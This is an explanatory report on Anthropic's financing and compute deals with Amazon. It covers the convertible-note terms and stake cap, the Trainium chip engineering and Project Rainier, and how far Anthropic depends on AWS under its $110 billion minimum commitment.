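# Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's Trainium chips

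## What Amazon paid for and what Anthropic promised

Anthropic, an AI company based in San Francisco, develops Claude, a family of large language models. It has been a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents out computers and chips, since 2021. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic. Anthropic made AWS its main cloud supplier and agreed to use chips that Amazon designs and to help develop the next ones.

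The chips are accelerators, meaning processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and they come from Annapurna Labs, a unit inside AWS. Amazon designed Trainium for training, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and Inferentia for inference, which means running a trained model. Trainium now does both jobs. AWS also rents out Nvidia's accelerators, as Amazon pointed out in its announcement of the 2023 deal. This matters for interpreting what Anthropic promised, because a company can do all of its computing at AWS without using Amazon's accelerators.

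### How the money went in

Amazon announced an investment of "up to $4 billion" in September 2023. *Amazon talks AI, not grocery, during Q3 call* (Wilson, 2023) reported that it had invested $1.25 billion by late October, which left an option to invest $2.75 billion more that Amazon later used in full. In November 2024 the companies announced another $4 billion, also paid in instalments, for a total of $8 billion. According to a summary of Amazon's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025), Amazon invested $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to invest another $1.4 billion in the fourth.

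In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded the whole $8.0 billion as convertible notes, so none of the money bought shares directly. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares under agreed conditions. Until it converts, the holder is a creditor with a claim to repayment but no vote.

The notes convert into shares at a price fixed in advance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the exhibits to its October 2026 Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed more in an amended filing in November. Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026).

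The number of shares is the principal divided by that price, and it does not change with the shares' value, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) concluded from the final prospectus in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) sold shares to the public at $83 each. At that price, a million dollars lent on the $2.09 terms is a claim on about 478,000 shares worth almost $40 million, while a million lent on the $5.05 terms is a claim on about 198,000 shares worth about $16 million.

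When Amazon converted some of the notes in early 2025, and more in early 2026, it received nonvoting preferred stock. Since the public offering it has held Class N stock, which carries no votes except in a few cases required by law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as "primarily strategic business partners". Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public buys, and they generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* described the 2023 stake as a minority one and the company's governance structure as unchanged. Neither company's announcement included a board seat for Amazon.

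Amazon's notes convert from debt to stock only while its stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found in the October S-1 that $6.2 billion of the notes should have converted but did not, because conversion would have raised Amazon's stake above 12%. That sum stayed a loan, on which Anthropic pays no interest.

Zinner's article is a newsletter piece with a bot as co-author, so its figure is worth checking. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its remaining notes at $42.2 billion, including $36.3 billion of unrealized gain, which leaves a rough cost of $5.9 billion. The share count allows a closer check. Cape Fear Advisors put the notes' claim at 1.84 billion shares. If all $4 billion of the 2024 notes were outstanding at $5.05 a share, along with $2.2 billion of the 2023 notes at $2.09, the principal would be $6.2 billion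 and the claim would also be 1.84 billion shares.

Amazon can waive the 12% cap on its ownership, according to Zinner. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reported from the final prospectus that Amazon chose not to waive it for the public offering. Even so, Amazon converted more of its notes and ended up with about 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company. Lichtenberg does not explain how a holder under a 12% cap can own 14.6%. The cap probably counts shares that do not exist yet, such as those behind employees' stock awards and unconverted notes. A holding of 1.94 billion is 12% of about 16.2 billion shares, whereas 14.6% implies only about 13.3 billion outstanding. This is an inference from arithmetic, and the contract may define the cap differently. Converting every remaining note would take Amazon to 3.48 billion shares, or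 23.6%.

If a note never converts, Anthropic repays it in cash at maturity, unless Amazon prefers a set-off. In Zinner's account, a set-off lets Amazon deduct what Anthropic owes on the note from what Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes how cloud marketplaces bill customers for Claude, collect the payments and pass on the proceeds after taking a fee, so Amazon comes to owe Anthropic money in the normal course of business. If a $2 billion note fell due while Amazon was holding $3 billion of such proceeds, and the set-off right covered them, Amazon could keep $2 billion and hand over $1 billion without waiting for Anthropic to find the cash.

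At the offering price, this right is worth little. Each note converts into shares worth at least sixteen times its principal, so Amazon would want its money back only if the stock fell below about $5, or below about $2 for the older notes. The set-off protects Amazon if Anthropic's value collapses. For most purposes, the notes are like stock that Amazon has not yet received.

### What each company said about computing

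Besides the notes, Amazon got commitments from Anthropic about where it would run its models and on what hardware. Most of the public evidence for these commitments comes from four announcements, one from each company in each of two years. In 2024, Anthropic described AWS's new role and the joint engineering work on Trainium, and Amazon published its own account of the deal.

| Announcement | AWS's role | The chips |
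|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads" | Trainium and Inferentia, "in addition to existing solutions for model training and deployment" |
| Amazon, 2023 | The same title; Anthropic "plans to run the majority of its workloads on AWS" | Anthropic "will use" them "to build, train, and deploy its future foundation models" |
| Anthropic, 2024 | "our primary cloud and training partner" | Efficiency gains on Trainium that "we plan to leverage to train our most advanced foundation models" |
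| Amazon, 2024 | "primary training partner", and still primary cloud provider | Anthropic "will use" both lines "to train and deploy its future foundation models" |

The term "primary cloud provider" ranks AWS ahead of Anthropic's other current or potential suppliers but doesn't specify a quantity. Of the four texts, Amazon's comes closest to giving a number when it mentions "the majority" of workloads, but a majority could be 51% or 95%, and Amazon describes this only as something Anthropic "plans". Anthropic's announcement that year didn't mention a majority.

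The title added in 2024, "primary training partner", covers the making of new models, while the earlier title covered computing in general. The new title still specifies only a supplier, so Anthropic could have fully honoured it by training on Nvidia chips rented from AWS. AWS later built Anthropic a very large cluster of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, called Project Rainier, but the title didn't require this.

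Only the promise to use Trainium and Inferentia concerns the chips themselves, and the two companies described it differently. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would use the chips "in addition to existing solutions", meaning that it would also keep using whatever it already trained on. Amazon left out that qualifier. It listed among its headline terms that Anthropic would train and deploy "its future foundation models" on Amazon's chips, and a reader could easily take that to mean all of those models, on no other chips. Amazon's release also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but he did not say whether Anthropic would use other chips, only that the company was excited to use Trainium "to develop future foundation models".

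The two versions are still compatible, because a company can use a chip for every future model and use other chips for them too. Amazon's own release is also evidence against the stronger reading. If Anthropic planned to run a majority of its work on AWS, it planned to run the rest elsewhere, without Trainium, which Amazon offers through its own cloud. Anthropic's qualifier is therefore the better guide to what the parties had agreed. Amazon was selling the chip, which gave it a reason to phrase the commitment more broadly.

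A year later the two companies' wording was closer but still differed. Amazon again wrote "will use". Anthropic wrote "plan to leverage", this time without mentioning other hardware, and applied the phrase to its "most advanced" models. Anthropic's wording is stronger in one way, because it covers the work Anthropic cares about most, while Amazon's sentence would be true even if Anthropic trained only a small model on a few chips. But Anthropic stated a plan, which is weaker than a promise, and neither company gave a date or a number of chips.

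None of the four announcements commits Anthropic to using AWS or its chips exclusively. One early report on the November 2024 deal called AWS the "sole" place where Anthropic would train its models, but a later version changed this to "primarily". The correction matches both companies' wording, so the first version is not evidence of an exclusive deal. By 2026 Anthropic had also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, as Lichtenberg reported, which ruled out exclusivity.

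The only benefit Amazon described as exclusive was for its customers and did not involve chips. Under the 2024 terms, companies using Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Claude and other firms' models, would be able to fine-tune new Claude models on their own data before anyone else could. Amazon said they would "uniquely enjoy" this for each model "for a period of time". Because Amazon announced this exclusive right but none for training, there is weak evidence that Anthropic had not granted one for training.

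The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024, before the deal, that Amazon had asked Anthropic to use a large number of servers with Amazon's own chips as it discussed the new investment, and that Anthropic preferred servers with Nvidia's. This makes it plausible that the second $4 billion came with conditions about using Trainium, which would explain why the chips, an addition in 2023, were central to Anthropic's announcement in 2024. But the report describes a negotiation and does not establish what Anthropic signed, and neither company's announcement presented the money as conditional on use of the chips.

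Nobody could hold either company to the sentence "will use AWS Trainium and Inferentia chips" on the basis of the press release alone. Amazon closed both of its announcements with a legal notice warning that forward-looking statements are "inherently uncertain and difficult to predict" and listing words that mark such statements. The 2023 list includes "will", "use" and "train", and the 2024 list also includes "commitment". Such notices are routine and do not show that the underlying contract was weak.

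### The terms that stayed private

The commercial agreement between Anthropic and AWS would settle these questions, but neither company has published the 2023 or the 2024 version. Rijo's inventory of the S-1's 33 exhibits includes financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease and two office leases, but no cloud services contract with AWS. Anthropic also withheld parts of the financing agreements, including the units of computing capacity that determine when Amazon's later money becomes available.

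So the public does not know how many chips Anthropic agreed to use in 2023 or 2024, or whether it agreed to any number. Neither company has said what share of training had to happen at AWS to count as "primary", how long the commitments were to last, or what Amazon could do if Anthropic fell short. The public also does not know whether any instalment of the $8 billion depended on Anthropic's use of Trainium.

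The strongest public evidence that chip use was part of a contract is in Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026, which describes a commercial arrangement with Anthropic, mainly for cloud services, "which includes the use of AWS chips". This statement is more trustworthy than either press release because Amazon answers to securities regulators for its quarterly reports, but it gives no amount and does not show whether the term dates back to 2023. After that quarter ended, the companies amended the arrangement. It now has a minimum spend of $110 billion over ten years and, in Amazon's description, "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips". Amazon did not say what those obligations are or which company bears them.

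## What building on Trainium involves, from chip design to Project Rainier

A Trainium chip's performance depends heavily on its software, and Anthropic writes a good part of that software itself. Its engineers first tested the chip in 2022, a year before Amazon invested. Goldman (2025) describes in *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* how they asked Annapurna Labs for access, declined to explain what they wanted to build, and came back after a weekend with a full report of their tests. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, had tried to run a few small neural networks and found that some basic functions did not work. According to Semafor, a news site, an Anthropic employee also found a compiler flaw that was slowing the chip down. Annapurna made repairs while Anthropic kept testing.

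### From kernels to the next chip

Engineers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX. Neuron, the AWS software for Trainium, includes a compiler that translates this code into instructions for the chip. The compiler must handle any model, so its instructions often leave parts of the chip idle. For operations that a model repeats constantly, an engineer can instead write a kernel by hand, a small program that specifies which data the chip moves and when.

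Anthropic announced in 2024 that it was writing such kernels and contributing to Neuron. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) reported in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that some of Anthropic's programmers go a level lower and write assembly, the chip's own instructions written one at a time. They saw this as a way around Neuron's weaknesses at the time. Amazon helped by agreeing to open up Trainium's instruction set, the list of commands the chip can carry out. Nvidia obscures the instruction set of its chips, and Brown told Semafor that Anthropic had hired engineers who could reverse-engineer it.

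*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports AWS's figures for how much hand-written kernels speed up training. With Neuron's automatic compiler, Trainium3 reaches 43% of its theoretical peak speed when training certain dense models (models that use all their parts for every word). With hand-written kernels, it can sustain about 60%. If both figures held for the same model, the same chips would do about 40% more training with hand-written kernels. AWS has an interest in favorable figures, and Anthropic has not published its own.

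Kernel work also produces information for the chip designers. Neuron's profiler shows how busy each part of the chip is at each moment, so an engineer can see, for example, that the arithmetic units keep stopping to wait for memory. A better kernel may fix that. If it can't, Annapurna has to build a chip with faster memory. Amazon wrote in April 2026 that feedback from Claude's training shapes the next generation of chips and that the two engineering teams are in touch almost daily.

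The hardware half of this loop is slow. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna, told Goldman that a new chip takes 18 to 36 months to deliver. On that schedule, a request Anthropic made in December 2024 would show up in working chips between June 2026 and December 2027, so Anthropic has to guess what its models will need by then.

The companies' announcements do not name any feature of a finished chip that came from Anthropic, but outside analysts have guessed at its influence. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen thought Amazon and Anthropic had compromised over how to divide Trainium2's connections between nearby chips and the rest of the cluster. Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*, believed Anthropic was heavily involved in a later redesign of the network.

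The order in which AWS builds software features is better evidence of Anthropic's influence. Trainium3 came out without a mode that lets programmers treat the whole chip as a single device. Many researchers would find this easier, but Patel and colleagues reported that the mode was a low priority for Anthropic because its engineers prefer to control each chip's cores separately. AWS planned to add the mode in mid-2026.

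### Who designs, makes and owns the chip

Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Trainium2 was "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program", which describes Anthropic's influence fairly but is misleading about its legal position. According to Patel and colleagues, Annapurna designs Trainium3's logic, Alchip turns it into a physical layout and designs the package, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip. Anthropic does none of this work. Amazon did not name the manufacturer when it launched the chip, as Fortune (2025) noted, so this account rests on SemiAnalysis's reporting.

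The same analysts found that Trainium3 exists in two versions with separate mask sets, the patterns a factory uses to print a chip. Alchip owns one set and Annapurna owns the other, which will be used to make most of the chips. Owning a mask set does not determine who owns the patents or the underlying design, but no public document gives Anthropic a share of them. The companies have not published terms covering the ideas Anthropic's engineers contribute or the kernels they write. Amazon says Anthropic's feedback benefits other AWS customers, so Anthropic evidently has no exclusive claim to the improved chips.

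### How the chips fit together

Compute is how fast a chip does arithmetic, in teraflops (trillions of operations a second) or petaflops (thousands of teraflops). Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on the more precise 16-bit ones. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read data from its own memory, in terabytes a second. The Trainium3 figures come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) and SemiAnalysis, and the Trainium2 figures come from SemiAnalysis and Amazon (2024).

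| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak compute, 16-bit | 667 teraflops | About the same |
| Peak compute, 8-bit | 1.3 petaflops | 2.52 petaflops |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 144 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 terabytes a second | 4.9 terabytes a second |
| Chips in the largest UltraServer | 64 | 144 |

A large model does not fit on one chip, so the connections between chips matter almost as much as the chips. AWS puts 16 Trainium2 chips in a server and joins four servers into an UltraServer of 64 chips, using fast cables called NeuronLink. Each chip has direct links to at most six neighbours and reaches the others through them. Beyond the UltraServer, data travels over a network called EFA, which Patel and colleagues calculated is about 25 times slower per chip. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one UltraServer. However,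 one failed chip stops all 64 from doing useful work.

AWS's newer Trainium3 racks add switches that let any chip in the UltraServer reach any other. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of their specialised parts, which may be on distant chips.

Amazon advertises 4.4 times more compute for a Trainium3 UltraServer than for its predecessor, but more than half of that gain comes from having 144 chips instead of 64. Each chip is about 1.9 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic and barely faster in 16-bit. Patel and colleagues expected AWS to deliver most of its Trainium3 chips in 2026 in an air-cooled version with 64 chips.

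### How a slower chip can be cheaper

Nvidia's GB200, on sale at the same time as Trainium2, is much faster. Ontiveros and colleagues put one GB200 processor at 2,500 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which is 3.7 times Trainium2's compute and 2.8 times its bandwidth.

Suppose that an hour on a Trainium2 chip costs $1 and an hour on a GB200 processor costs $3, which are assumed prices chosen to keep the example simple. Trainium2 can read at most 10,440 terabytes from its memory in an hour. The GB200 can read 28,800 terabytes, or 9,600 per dollar, so the slower Trainium2 reads about 9% more for the money. The GB200 is better value for arithmetic, since a dollar an hour rents 833 teraflops of it and only 667 of Trainium2.

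Which of these matters depends on the job. A model writing text has to read its weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory again for each new word or piece of a word, and it does fairly little arithmetic with them each time. Reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model produces many attempts and learns from their scores, involves a lot of this writing. Ontiveros and colleagues considered Anthropic the most aggressive AI company in expanding reinforcement learning, and they attributed its choice of Trainium2 to this. In their cost estimates, as in the example, training compute is much cheaper on Nvidia's chips and bandwidth is cheaper on Trainium2.

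Amazon's own cost claims are harder to use. In 2024 it advertised 30–40% better price-performance for Trainium2 than for the GPU servers it then rented out, but Amazon sets the prices of both. In December 2025 it said that customers including Anthropic were cutting training costs by "up to 50%". That is the maximum across those customers, so Anthropic's saving could be much smaller. Amazon had also promised savings of up to 50% in 2023 for the first Trainium, which hardly anyone was using to train large language models.

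Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* estimates that Anthropic pays around $20 billion per gigawatt of capacity under its 2026 agreement, compared with $40 billion to $50 billion for other frontier data centers. This comparison is weak evidence that Trainium is cheap. The lower number appears to be $100 billion divided by 5 gigawatts, but Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion and gets up to 5 gigawatts, so the actual price per gigawatt is probably higher. The comparison also sets ten years of payments to a cloud provider against the cost of building a data center.

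### Project Rainier

Amazon announced Project Rainier in December 2024 as a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips, with more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its then-current models. The main known site is in New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County, Indiana. *Project Rainier*, from gentic.news, describes 1,200 acres of former farmland and an investment of about $11 billion. The outlet is a minor source, and its investment figure is for the Indiana campus, whereas Amazon says the cluster spans several U.S. data centers.

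gentic.news dates the groundbreaking to September 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the report by Patel and colleagues that seven buildings already stood there in December. Those buildings had 455 megawatts of power for computing between them, and AWS planned nine more, for a total of 1,040 megawatts. The analysts estimated that an UltraServer of 64 chips draws 48 kilowatts. At that rate half a million chips need about 375 megawatts, so the first seven buildings could have powered them all, had AWS not also wanted the space for other machines.

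Progress was fast, but problems in assembling the Trainium systems caused delays. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues counted three AWS campuses for Anthropic in the last stages of construction, with a total capacity of over 1.3 gigawatts, and thought that the campuses were earning little so far because of these delays. AWS declared the cluster operational on October 29, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025). By Amazon's count, it had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Their combined peak 16-bit compute equals that of roughly 133,000 GB200 processors.

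Accounts of Rainier often confuse the number of chips in the cluster with the total number of Trainium2 chips Anthropic uses. Amazon wrote at the launch that it expected Claude to run on more than a million chips by the end of 2025, counting both training and inference. Constellation Research took this as the planned size of Rainier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, encouraged that reading a day later by describing a cluster of "500,000 plus chips going to 1 million", as PPC Land reported.

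In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Amazon's announcement of the same agreement put the number of chips in Rainier at nearly half a million. If that figure was current, more than half of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were elsewhere in AWS. But Amazon may have been repeating Rainier's size at launch, in which case Rainier could have held most of the million.

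It's also unclear whether Anthropic has ever used the whole cluster for one job. Gadi Hutt of Annapurna told Semafor that the buildings would work as a single computer and that customers could train across all of it. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen expected this to be difficult, because in ordinary training the chips regularly stop to combine their results, and EFA is slow. They thought Anthropic would need big advances in asynchronous training, in which groups of chips carry on without waiting for one another. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said how Anthropic handled this.

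### Does Trainium work for frontier models?

SemiAnalysis's *Amazon Anthropic* (Patel, 2023) called Trainium and Inferentia2 "poorly adapted" for large language models. The firm later attributed this to many software bugs and slow connections between chips. Amazon's customers seem to have agreed. An internal Amazon document from April 2024, which Semafor quoted from Business Insider, put Trainium's use among AWS's largest customers at 0.5% of the use of Nvidia's GPUs. All of this concerns the chips before Trainium2.

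The first public result for Claude on Trainium2 came in December 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, could answer up to 60% faster on the new chip. This figure is about inference only, though people sometimes cite it as proof that Trainium2 is good for training. The faster version cost 25% more than the standard one, at $1 instead of $0.80 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $5 instead of $4 per million output tokens. An operator can often make a model answer faster by serving fewer users at once on each chip, which raises the cost of each answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the chip was cheaper, but it does show that Anthropic had Claude running well on Trainium2 within weeks of the second investment.

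SemiAnalysis gradually became more positive about Trainium over the following year. In December 2024 its analysts wrote that Trainium2 was "not a proven 'training' chip" and expected it to do mostly inference. In September 2025 they still called it largely unproven, so they considered Anthropic's bet on it bold. By December 2025 they were describing Trainium3 as a potential challenger to Nvidia. They also noted that Anthropic's head of performance had publicly rated Trainium's profiling tools well above Nvidia's. Amazon partly owns Anthropic, but he was judging tools that his own team uses.

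By 2026 the best evidence that Trainium worked well for Claude was how much Anthropic used it. Anthropic's customers were already complaining about capacity, so the company would hardly have kept a million chips that served Claude badly, or committed to three generations of them. This evidence is nearly conclusive for inference, and Amazon also says that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium.

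Less is public about training. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had trained its earlier Claude models on Google's and Nvidia's chips and had agreed to train the next one on Rainier. Amazon has since written that Anthropic uses Rainier to train Claude and build future versions. In their announcements, neither company has named a Claude model that Anthropic trained on Trainium or given the share of any model's training done there. Their statements are consistent with either of two possibilities: Anthropic may be training its largest models on Trainium from start to finish, or it may be using the chips mainly for reinforcement learning, where their bandwidth matters most, and doing the earlier stages on other hardware.

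## How dependent Anthropic became on Amazon's chips

A company's dependence on a supplier is how much it would lose, and for how long, if the supplier withdrew capacity or raised its price. Anthropic depends on Amazon technically, because it has tuned kernels and other code to Trainium; contractually, because it must pay Amazon whether or not it uses the machines; and commercially, because many customers buy Claude through Bedrock. These can change separately, so if Anthropic rewrote all its code for another chip, it would still owe Amazon the same amount.

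### The $110 billion minimum

In its promises of 2023 and 2024, Anthropic called AWS "primary" but did not commit to an amount. In April 2026 it agreed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and to pay Amazon the difference if it spends less. It can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy the breach. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes these terms from the first amendment to the S-1, filed on November 2. According to Zinner, certain adjustments and exceptions apply to the shortfall payment, but using less capacity than expected does not release Anthropic.

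The minimum averages $11 billion a year. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of capacity over the ten years, it would owe another $30 billion for capacity it didn't use. Spending probably won't be that even, since Amazon has yet to build much of the capacity.

If Anthropic's spending on AWS use falls below the $110 billion minimum, a rival supplier has to compete with capacity that Anthropic is paying for anyway. Suppose Anthropic is on track to use $80 billion of AWS capacity and needs an extra training run that would cost $2 billion there. Running it at AWS raises use to $82 billion and cuts the shortfall to $28 billion, so Anthropic still pays $110 billion in total. If a rival does the same run for $1.2 billion, Anthropic pays $111.2 billion. The rival's 40% lower price is therefore not enough to win the work, unless its chips finish the run so much sooner or better that the difference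 is worth $1.2 billion. If Anthropic were on track to use $115 billion instead, choosing the rival would save it $800 million.

The Amazon minimum restricts Anthropic only if it would otherwise spend less than that on AWS. Sean puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, Anthropic could meet the minimum by spending about 28% of that money on AWS and the rest elsewhere.

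A shortfall becomes likely if Anthropic's business shrinks. Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that about 80% of first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Its purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

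Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could still pay if demand were weaker than expected. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised $81.3 billion by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That would cover a $30 billion shortfall, but a slump bad enough to cause one would also leave Anthropic short on other contracts.

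Anthropic also has minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft. In a slump, it would be paying for unused TPUs (Google's accelerators) as well as unused Trainium chips, and it could choose between them based on how well each did the work. Amazon's minimum therefore protects Amazon much more against new suppliers than against Google.

### Whether the minimum requires Trainium

The minimum is a sum of money owed to Amazon, and in principle Anthropic could spend some of it on AWS products other than Trainium. In its April announcement, Anthropic said the commitment was to "AWS technologies", which it said spans Trainium2 through Trainium4 and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processors. At least part of the money is therefore for something other than Trainium. Neither company has said whether renting Nvidia's chips from AWS would count.

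Most of the money will probably go to Trainium, since the arrangement includes the use of AWS chips. Anthropic named no Nvidia hardware in the announcement, and the only capacity it gave a date for was nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026, out of up to five gigawatts in total.

Anthropic has more freedom in the later years because it has an option, but no obligation, to buy the generations after Trainium4. Its duty to spend still runs until April 2036, when the chips named in the agreement will be old. If Amazon's chips fell behind in the 2030s, Anthropic could decline the new ones, but it would have to spend the rest of its minimum on older Trainium chips or on something else from AWS.

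### The argument that Anthropic is locked in

The argument that Anthropic is locked in to Trainium rests on four premises. Anthropic's fastest code works only on Trainium, no other supplier has a million spare accelerators, Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion whether or not it leaves, and many customers buy Claude through Amazon. According to this argument, Anthropic therefore cannot leave, and Amazon can dictate terms.

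Anthropic's Trainium kernels would be worthless on any other chip, but the company would not have to start from nothing if it switched, because it already runs Claude on TPUs and on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the S-1 that it manages this hardware "as a single, fungible pool", meaning one part can stand in for another. Software that Anthropic calls its orchestration layer assigns jobs to chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that this took "years of significant investment to build".

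"Fungible" probably overstates how interchangeable the chips are. If every chip did every job equally well, Anthropic would gain little from choosing among them so carefully. Inference is also easier to move than training. An operator can send the next customer's question to a different chip, but moving a large training run partway through means transferring its saved state and getting the whole job to run efficiently on a different network. Anthropic has already done much of the work needed to switch chips for inference. Outsiders can't tell how much it has done for training, because the company hasn't said which runs it can move.

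This flexibility also makes Claude less reliable. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic explained why Claude's answers had intermittently got worse in August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, then one of Anthropic's main models, in the worst hour. A configuration error on TPU servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third fault involved a hidden flaw in the TPU compiler, which could exclude the most probable next word from Claude's options.

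At the time, Anthropic was serving Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so users' complaints did not point to one cause, and Anthropic took weeks to sort them out. Each extra type of chip adds another compiler that can go wrong and another set of tests to run before any change. But the two TPU faults could not spread to the Trainium servers. A company that ran everything on one type of chip would find such a fault sooner, but would have no other chips to serve its customers on in the meantime.

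The strongest argument that Anthropic is locked in to Trainium is about capacity. Even if its code is portable, Anthropic can move it only if other chips are available. By SemiAnalysis's figures, replacing a million Trainium2 chips, roughly what Anthropic uses, would take about 270,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors for jobs limited by arithmetic and about 360,000 for jobs limited by memory bandwidth. Even with its resources, Amazon took about a year to build Project Rainier, which has half a million Trainium2 chips.

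Anthropic has large contracts with other suppliers. The figures below come from Sean and Zinner. SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, rents out Nvidia GPUs.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Yearly pace | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion on average | Unremedied serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion on average | Unremedied serious breach by Amazon |
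| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion on average | Unremedied serious breach by Microsoft; it can also cancel capacity not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion once all capacity is delivered | 90 days' notice, after initial terms ending in early 2027 |

Anthropic's commitments to Amazon's competitors grew during the autumn. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that a confidential draft of the S-1, which Reuters saw in September, listed minimum commitments of $111.1 billion to Google and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. Amazon's minimum was already $110 billion and did not change. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, and AMD has agreed to supply capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth over $20 billion. Amazon's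 minimum is about 12% of the $900.9 billion total.

That percentage makes Anthropic look less dependent than it is today, because it compares promises stretching to 2045 instead of the machines running now. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes argued that Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller AI company has, but he distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that already has permits and power. A TPU due in 2029 can't replace a Trainium chip that Amazon withdraws in 2027. SpaceXAI's capacity arrives sooner, but SpaceXAI can cancel on 90 days' notice, which makes that capacity a weak substitute for a ten-year contract.

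Some evidence suggests that replacement capacity costs more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, about half of its compute and infrastructure costs. Anthropic told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It attributed the quarter's operating loss mainly to this spending and to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program.

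The same figure suggests that Anthropic could find at least some replacement capacity, since it can buy $5 billion of computing in three months. Anthropic didn't say how much more it paid. If the premium were 50%, replacing $11 billion a year of AWS capacity would cost $16.5 billion a year. The total cost would also depend on which company ended the relationship. If Amazon withdrew the capacity and this counted as a serious breach, Anthropic could stop paying Amazon and would bear only the extra $5.5 billion a year. If Anthropic left by choice, it would pay the full $16.5 billion a year and still owe Amazon its minimum.

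Anthropic treats a loss of supply as a serious risk. In the September draft, it warned that its business could be harmed if its compute were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". In the public version, Forlini found a warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs", since they develop competing AI products on the same kind of hardware. Companies list every possible risk in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings alone don't show that Anthropic expects trouble. But Anthropic is also spending money on the problem. It has begun leasing chips for data centers dedicated to its own use. Partners secure the buildings and power under this program, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct.

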